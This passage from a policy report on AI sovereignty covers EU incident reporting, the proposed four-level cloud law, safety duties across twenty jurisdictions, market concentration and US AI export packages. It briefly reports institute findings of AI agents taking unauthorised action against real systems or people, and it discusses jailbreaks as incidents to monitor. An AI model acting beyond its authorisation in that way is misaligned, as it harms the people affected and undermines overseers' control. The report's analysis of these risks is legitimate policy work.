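EU governments are separately negotiating changes to how companies report cyber and data incidents. According to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the Council, which represents those governments, wants one entry point for reports in each country and clearer arrangements for cross-border incidents. This could leave the hospital with fewer forms to fill in, but it would help the model provider only if the authorities also passed on what they learned about the model.

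The example is also a favourable case, because a death clearly meets the threshold for a serious incident. If the hospital had restored its systems from a backup before anyone was hurt, the same jailbreak might not have counted as one. Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared the EU's and California's reporting rules and found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. Split hosting makes the second gap worse, because a campaign spread over many partner clouds might leave none of the operators with a serious incident to report.

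### The proposed cloud law and its four levels

The AI Act regulates how safe a model is but not who controls the computers it runs on. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, is meant to regulate that control. It would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels, each adding to the requirements of the one below. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) list the criteria.

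| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign control of the cloud company | Allowed | Allowed, if it can't be used to read data or disrupt the service | Not allowed, unless the Commission has approved the country | Not allowed |
| Staff | Outside support allowed, with safeguards | In the EU; EU citizens if the buyer asks | EU citizens | EU citizens |
| Foreign software | No general limit | Audits of security-relevant code, no harmful remote features, a plan for replacing it | Same as level 2 | No foreign company may control how it develops |
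| Who checks | The company itself, with a review by the national authority unless it is small | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | Independent auditor |

At every level, the company must be established in the EU and keep its servers there, although a level 1 buyer can ask for something else.

Governments would have a year from the law's entry into force to identify public activities that matter for public order, such as policing, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. Other public bodies would need at least level 1. A body on the wrong kind of cloud would have up to 12 months to move. Buyers could depart from the rules if no suitable service existed, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or if complying would cost disproportionately more. Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* reports that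 the Commission expects only 1% of public services to need level 4.

The Commission published the level 2 rules on foreign control nine days before the June order, but they come close to describing it. A foreign-owned cloud would have to show that its owner can't make it carry out another country's embargoes or similar measures, unless EU or national law accepts them. An American-owned company would find this hard to prove. A European operator such as S3NS is in a better position at levels 2 and 3, but Google's control over the underlying software would seem to rule it out of level 4.

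The criteria don't mention model weights, so it is unclear whether an American model could run on a level 4 cloud. If weights count as software, even an open-weight American model might not meet the criteria, because a foreign company designed it. The criteria don't cover hardware, so a level 4 cloud could still use Nvidia's chips. The proposal's only provision for AI systems as such is that public buyers should give some credit for European technology when they compare innovative products, but that credit can't decide the contract.

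### Could the law keep safety data in Europe?

At level 1, customer data must stay in the EU unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise. This data includes metadata and telemetry, the technical measurements a service sends back about its own use. A ministry on a level 1 cloud could still let an American provider's monitoring system send alerts to the United States if the ministry put that in the contract.

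From level 2 upwards, another clause bars data "generated by using the audited service" from leaving the Union "in any case". Levels 2 and 3, at least, also repeat the exception for transfers that a buyer requires, so the two clauses conflict. The list of evidence for auditors supports the strict reading, because its suggested contract terms keep logs and telemetry in the EU and forbid using data to improve the service or its models.

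Read strictly, this rule would stop even an alert with no prompt attached. Suppose OpenAI's software scans a police force's records on a level 2 cloud and flags serious cyber misuse. The alert comes from the force's use of the service, so sending the alert's category and severity to San Francisco could break the rule. Staff at a European subsidiary could perhaps handle the alert, provided the American parent had no access to the data, but they might still be unable to use the case to improve the filter.

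None of the four levels has an exception for safety monitoring or incident reports. Reports to the AI Office would be no problem, since it is in the EU. But the AI Act relies on the provider to make them, and an American provider may not know that an incident happened. The Commission could fix this with a narrow exception for alerts that contain no customer content. Or operators could send a description of each new jailbreak to the AI Office, which could remove anything sensitive and pass the rest to the provider.

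Another criterion could hinder warnings to Washington. A cloud company under foreign control must guarantee that its home country doesn't require it to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. The aim is presumably to keep foreign spies from learning about flaws in European systems. But after the June order, Anthropic promised to notify the US government promptly of significant jailbreaks. If Washington made such notice compulsory for American cloud companies, and the Commission treated jailbreaks as software vulnerabilities, those companies could fail even level 1.

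All of this may change. The European Parliament's procedure page, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, confirms that Parliament and the Council decide as equals. Parliament's two lead negotiators presented their draft amendments on 11 November. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, the amendments would relax the rules on keeping telemetry and metadata in Europe, which might let some alerts leave. They would also extend the assessments to critical private services, such as those in energy and health, and cut the time for moving off an unsuitable cloud to six months. techUK, a British industry body that wants access for British companies, doubts that Parliament and the Council will accept all of this. The negotiators want to keep defence and national security in the act, but the Council's draft leaves them out.

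Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the provisional date for a committee vote, with the full Parliament voting in April. Final adoption is unlikely before late 2027. Even if the law passes in its present form, it lets the Commission amend the criteria later and requires a review at least every 18 months.

### What twenty jurisdictions require

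Outside the EU, binding duties on model developers are rare. Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and 19 countries and territories, none of which they counted as home to a frontier developer. They excluded the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they read the original texts of laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills, and recorded an area as empty only after completing a search. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

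The study covers four areas:

- assessment of systemic risks
- evaluation of models and checks on claims about them
- prohibitions, with monitoring for breaches
- reporting of serious incidents

Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law. Only the EU has binding, economy-wide law in all four. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

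Among the countries in the earlier sections, South Korea comes closest. It has binding, economy-wide duties to assess and manage risks, but its incident reporting covers only particular sectors. Japan has general provisions in all four areas, but none are binding. Chile has bills in three areas and nothing on incident reporting. The UAE also has no incident-reporting provision aimed at general-purpose models, so if one of OpenAI's models in Abu Dhabi contributed to a death, any duty to report it would have to come from more general law. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions lack such a provision.

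Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the results with a named authority. A provider could therefore assess the same model for several countries without showing the results to any of their regulators.

The EU's lead partly reflects the method, as Schwab and colleagues acknowledge, because they based their definitions and four areas partly on the AI Act. They also studied what the rules require rather than what companies do, and left out defence and national security, where many isolated systems run. These limits affect the finding about binding law less than the overall ranking, since a country either has such a law or doesn't. That finding also fits the sovereignty cases well, since neither South Korea nor the UAE has matched the EU's duties to report problems with a model.

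### What institutes and companies share by choice

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only binding international treaty on AI, but Schwab and colleagues found no duties in it specific to general-purpose models. Cooperation on incidents therefore depends mostly on goodwill. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science helps national safety institutes compare testing methods, but it doesn't oblige them to tell each other about incidents. An institute that tested a model under a confidentiality agreement may not be free to do so.

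Some organisations publish what they find. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute described 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of similar incidents in their own tests. Other institutes could learn from all three accounts. But these incidents happened in tests, and the organisations running them had a reason to publish and the staff to investigate. A ministry that discovers misuse of its own chatbot may lack both the staff and the reason to publish.

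Companies have a narrower arrangement. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to make it easier to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement can help Google block an attack that Anthropic saw first, but it doesn't give regulators the right to see what the members exchange. It also doesn't bind the local companies that run partner clouds, so if the Belgian cloud operator kept the hospital's logs to itself, the members would have no information from those logs to share.

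## Whether the global market is fragmenting

The gaps in Europe's incident reporting would matter less if a few companies ran and developed nearly every model. Whether the market is moving away from that depends on what you count, because four things can fragment:

- where the models run
- who operates the machines they run on
- who develops the models
- who supplies the chips and cloud software

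If a Polish bank stops using OpenAI's API and starts running Google's Gemma in its own data centre, the market gains a location and an operator but no new developer, and the chips probably still come from Nvidia. New operators, developers and chip suppliers also affect safety differently. A new operator adds a separate set of logs, and a new developer adds another set of trained refusals. A new chip supplier has little effect on misuse, but it makes it harder for one government to cut off a country's chip supply.

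### The same market counted by host and by developer

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every company's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and the score falls towards zero as a market splits among many small companies.

In this invented example, ten countries each account for a tenth of all model use, and each has its own national host. Eight hosts run the same developer's models, and the other two each use a different developer. The third row shows what happens if two of the eight switch to domestic models trained from scratch. The last column divides 10,000 by the index, which gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index.

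| What the index counts | Shares (%) | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Ten shares of 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Developers | 80, 10, 10 | 6,600 | 1.5 |
| Developers, after two countries switch | 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 4,000 | 2.5 |

A jailbreak that works on the leading developer's model could at first affect 80% of all use in this market, but each host would see only the attacks on the tenth it serves. The market therefore has a drawback of concentration (a shared flaw) and a drawback of fragmentation (logs split among hosts).

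The third row also depends on what counts as a new developer. If the two countries adapted the leading developer's open weights, as Ukraine is doing with Gemma, an index based on the origin of the weights would stay at 6,600.

### More hosts, but mostly American technology

Nobody publishes the shares needed to calculate the index for real sovereign deployments. In a July 2026 survey, Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford's AI institute, HAI, counted offers instead. They reviewed the main sovereignty programmes of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, using official announcements where they could and press reports otherwise. They found 18 country initiatives by OpenAI and 25 countries, from Ecuador to Vietnam, where Nvidia had led or supported an "AI factory", a data centre designed and equipped for AI.

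These totals depend heavily on marketing. The researchers counted an Nvidia project only if the company or an official partner called it an AI factory, so an ordinary data centre with the same chips didn't qualify. They left out Amazon's regional storage because Amazon didn't sell it as a sovereignty product. They also didn't map disconnected clouds, many of which are secret. A small school project and a huge data centre each count as one OpenAI initiative. The survey is good evidence that sovereignty products have spread, but it doesn't measure how much anyone uses them.

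Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all given money to HAI, and one of the four researchers is a consultant to Google. HAI says funders have no control over its research. The researchers conclude that many of the offers change how a country depends on these companies without ending the dependence, which isn't especially flattering to the funders. For example, a government that builds everything on Nvidia's products would have to rewrite much of its code to switch to another company's chips.

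Sales figures support that conclusion. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion for Nvidia, or 14% of its revenue. Most of that money presumably pays for computing capacity in new places under new operators, but all of it goes to one American supplier. An industrial cloud that Nvidia launched with Deutsche Telekom likewise reduces German companies' reliance on Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but it still runs on Nvidia's hardware. Those three companies have more than half of the global cloud infrastructure market, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*.

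Smaller companies that sell sovereign AI also mostly depend on foreign technology. Sovereign Australia AI plans to train a model on Australian data but relies on Nvidia's chips. Sovereignty can even reduce the number of developers. Canada's Cohere, for example, is acquiring Germany's Aleph Alpha to offer a stronger alternative to the large American companies.

Local operators don't always offer better terms. The research firm Omdia examined the contracts and certifications of 35 sovereign AI providers in 20 countries. Cyprus Mail's *Sovereign AI boom raises questions over provider accountability* (2026) reports that 28% disclosed no evidence for their sovereignty claims, and some expected customers to pay for an audit. American providers were more transparent and had better contracts than most local ones, except in India. Transparency matters for safety because a hospital that can't check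 who has administrator access doesn't know who could read its logs or turn off its filters.

### Have buyers moved to domestic models?

Omdia also found that up to 45% of large companies plan to add or replace a technology supplier within 18 months for sovereignty or compliance reasons. This is weak evidence of a move to domestic AI, because the figure describes plans, covers all information and communications technology, and counts additions as well as replacements. For example, it would include a bank that plans to add a local network operator for sovereignty reasons but keep using ChatGPT.

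Data on actual use mostly compare the United States with China. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) compares the two countries' chatbots using website traffic from 135 countries. In a summary of the study, Wang and Siler-Evans report that monthly visits rose from about 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025, when American services received about 93% of them. The study tracked seven American sites and thirteen Chinese ones (Conversable Economist, *US China Competition for AI Markets*, 2026). If a French user switched from ChatGPT to Mistral's chatbot, that person's visits would drop out of the data. The data also exclude use through an API or on a company's own machines.

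Figures from software developers are very different. The share in South China Morning Post's *China’s open-source models make up 30% of global AI usage* (2025) covers usage on OpenRouter, a service through which developers can reach many companies' models, rather than usage worldwide. Shah's *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025) traces the figure to a report by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) used OpenRouter's rankings to report 5.16 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 2.7 trillion for American ones.

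Both sets of data could be accurate. Website visits mostly come from people who type questions into a chatbot, and many of them use the best-known one. Developers on OpenRouter can easily compare prices and switch models. OpenRouter's figures exclude large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or through Amazon's cloud, as well as people who run downloaded models. Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue, because a cheap model can process a lot of text for little money.

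No public dataset appears to show how many buyers have replaced a foreign model with a domestic one. The earlier cases don't show a general move to domestic models either. Ukraine's public-services assistant still runs on Gemini, Estonia's school tutor runs on OpenAI's technology, and the developers of South Korea's national models are still competing for government support. Governments could settle the question by publishing, for each contract, who developed the model, whose weights it started from and how much people used it each month.

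### China was already separate

American companies' services never reached the whole world. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces China's separation from American services to its internet controls, which drove out Google and excluded Facebook and Twitter. China set out its policy of "cyber sovereignty" in a 2010 white paper, long before ChatGPT. Few Chinese users have left an American chatbot for a domestic one, because American services weren't openly available to them.

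Microsoft's estimates fit this history. According to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026), Microsoft put DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba. American services face restrictions in Belarus and Cuba, and both countries use little AI overall. DeepSeek's share was low in Europe and North America. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) measures AI use with data from the company's own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. Figures for countries where people mostly use Chinese phones probably depend more on that adjustment.

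Chinese models have since spread well beyond restricted markets. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *The Other AI Race* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in 140 markets, including Brazil and India, within weeks of its release. Carnegie expected cheaper, "good enough" Chinese models to become the default in many poorer countries. Microsoft found that DeepSeek was often popular where Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers made it the default chatbot on their phones.

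DeepSeek runs its app for all users, but thousands of operators can download its open weights and run the same model themselves. Downloads therefore fragment the operation of models much more than their development.

*Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, argues that China's open models reinforce its industrial dominance. Whether those models keep spreading depends partly on how good they are. Stanford FSI describes two possible futures. In one, a few leading laboratories pull far ahead and countries need American access for the most important work. In the other, open models remain good enough for most purposes, and countries have less reason to accept American terms.

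### The American export packages

The US government is trying to win these markets with packages of American AI. Each must include chips and servers, data systems, models, security and applications for particular sectors. The executive order behind the programme, quoted by CyberScoop, is meant to get American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide.

Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains the rules for consortia that assemble AI export packages. A package automatically meets the American-content test if at least 51% of its hardware, by value, comes from the United States. Foreign companies can join a consortium unless they are based in China or under Chinese ownership or control. A consortium must name a target country or region and the foreign competition there, and its case is stronger if American involvement could stop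 a buyer from choosing Chinese technology.

Companies had submitted 78 applications by July. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department chose the first 33 consortia, led by 19 companies. The scheme is now called the American SI Exports Program, where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes the packages as a menu that US diplomats will offer to foreign buyers. Salesforce's package combines its own cloud and models with models from other companies. The consortia also get faster export-control reviews and help finding federal finance. From 30 November, companies can apply for support for a single deal without offering a full package.

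Selection gives these 33 packages government support but no export contract, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. To show an effect, the government would need to identify buyers who would otherwise have chosen a Chinese supplier or built their own system.

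If the packages sell, models will run in more countries, perhaps under local operators, while American companies keep control of development and much of the hardware. New chip rules could add to that control. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports that Commerce extended licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil at about the same time. A Malaysian buyer might prefer an approved package because its chips are likely to get a licence sooner.

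The programme could help safety if Commerce used its reviews to require a way of reporting misuse. The published criteria cover export control, end use and cybersecurity, which could include some of that requirement. But the department also promotes the packages it reviews, so it has a reason to avoid conditions that make them harder to sell.

### The case for national capacity

Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that a more diverse market would bring new money and ideas into AI and help companies outside the United States and China compete. It cites India's growing market for government services suited to developing countries, and European start-ups working on models that learn from the physical world. More developers would also make the industry less prone to groupthink and give any one country less power over the others.

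Resilience is the clearest link to safety. A hospital that uses Claude for discharge letters and keeps a domestic model as a backup can go on working after a shutdown like the one in June. The backup only has to be good enough to write the letters, but it has to come from a different developer, since a second region did not help in June. Using models from different developers also makes a single jailbreak less likely to work everywhere, though some techniques transfer between models.

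Stanford FSI adds that domestic capacity may deter a cut-off, because the threat is weaker against a country with an alternative. Other leverage, such as scarce minerals, may work only once, because suppliers will then look for ways around it.

Hosting all of a country's AI at home is also risky, because a missile could knock it out in wartime while a service hosted abroad kept running. In early 2026, Iran targeted American-owned data centres in the Gulf.

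### The cost of doing everything separately

Tanner and colleagues think almost no country can achieve complete independence in AI, because the supply chain runs from minerals and energy to chips, data and skilled people. Governments that attempt it may duplicate each other's work or pay for data centres that are half empty. Several American technology companies fund the two institutes behind that analysis and would lose business if countries became self-sufficient, but its description of the supply chain is easy to verify.

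Buyers also pay for separation. OpenAI's 10% regional surcharge is modest, but Meinhardt and colleagues note that sovereign clouds cost more and are more complicated to run than ordinary ones. Chatham House calls the extra cost of domestic products a "sovereignty premium" and warns that moving to a less mature supplier can introduce new security flaws, at least temporarily.

Duplication can reduce safety by spreading specialists too thinly. If ten countries each employed 15 people who could test models for dangerous capabilities, and a thorough test needed 50, the countries could test three models at once by working together, but none could properly test even one alone. A provider that supports many separate installations has a similar problem. With four model versions, three filter versions and five languages, it has 60 combinations to check, while a service with one model version and one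 filter version has only five in the same languages. These numbers are invented, but the combinations do multiply this way.

Countries can avoid some of this fragmentation by sharing. Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government identifies where it depends on others, spreads its risks among several suppliers and insists on standards that let it switch between them. A hospital network, for example, could require every application to work with models from at least two developers.

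A group of middle powers could build a "third stack" from open models and varied hardware. This would give them a larger market than any of them has alone, but they would have to agree on common standards and on who pays. Stanford FSI also expects that the United States might see the project as a threat and offer individual members separate deals to break it up.

### Can companies cope with different rules?

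The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that a single global system of rules is no longer realistic and that companies will do better by learning to work with several. Much of the important governance will happen where people use AI, such as banks' credit decisions and drug companies' laboratories. These industries already deal with different national regulators, and a hospital and a bank need different safeguards even in the same country.

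This argument is convincing for rules that a provider can follow at the same time. If one country requires a risk assessment and another a summary of training data, a provider can produce both. It can also apply the stricter of two safety standards everywhere. Chatham House suggests that companies build their internal rules in modules, so they can change the part for one country without rebuilding the rest.

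Direct conflicts between countries' rules are harder to resolve. If the proposed EU cloud rules required monitoring alerts to stay in Europe and another country required the provider to examine them within its own borders, no module could satisfy both. Constant change is also costly, and Chatham House thinks companies may often prefer strict but predictable rules to lenient ones that keep changing. A large provider can hire lawyers in twenty countries, but a small developer may drop some markets or spend money on compliance instead of testing.

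### Competition over terms, and weaker cooperation

Chatham House worries that some countries could make weak safeguards a selling point, much as a few countries have specialised in selling spyware to governments that can't develop their own. A government that wants a model for mass surveillance needs only one willing supplier. If each supplier independently had a 20% chance of agreeing, the government's chance of finding one would rise from 20% with one possible supplier to about 67% with five (1 − 0.8⁵). Real suppliers watch each other, so if one relaxed its terms, the others could become more likely to follow.

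A concentrated market doesn't remove this pressure. Anthropic came under pressure from the Pentagon, part of its own government, when it refused to let the US military use its models for certain purposes. Competition can also favour safety, because a hospital may choose a supplier that publishes its test results. The effect of competition depends on what buyers want and whether the law sets a minimum safety standard that every bidder must meet.

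Separate systems may also reduce governments' interest in working together. Chatham House reports that fewer governments are signing the statements from international AI summits. Stanford FSI finds that debates about sovereignty rarely focus on shared dangers such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, because many countries worry more about dependence and jobs. It says this could change if powerful models spread and attacks on power grids or hospitals made the danger more immediate.

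Chatham House also argues that a state may hesitate to attack systems it relies on, because the damage can spread back. In 2017, the NotPetya cyberattack, attributed to Russian proxies targeting Ukraine, caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide and hit Russian-linked systems too. If countries used entirely separate technology, an attacker would have less to fear. But that fear didn't prevent NotPetya, so shared systems are at best a weak deterrent. Most countries are also far from complete separation as long as their AI runs on the same few companies' chips and cloud software.
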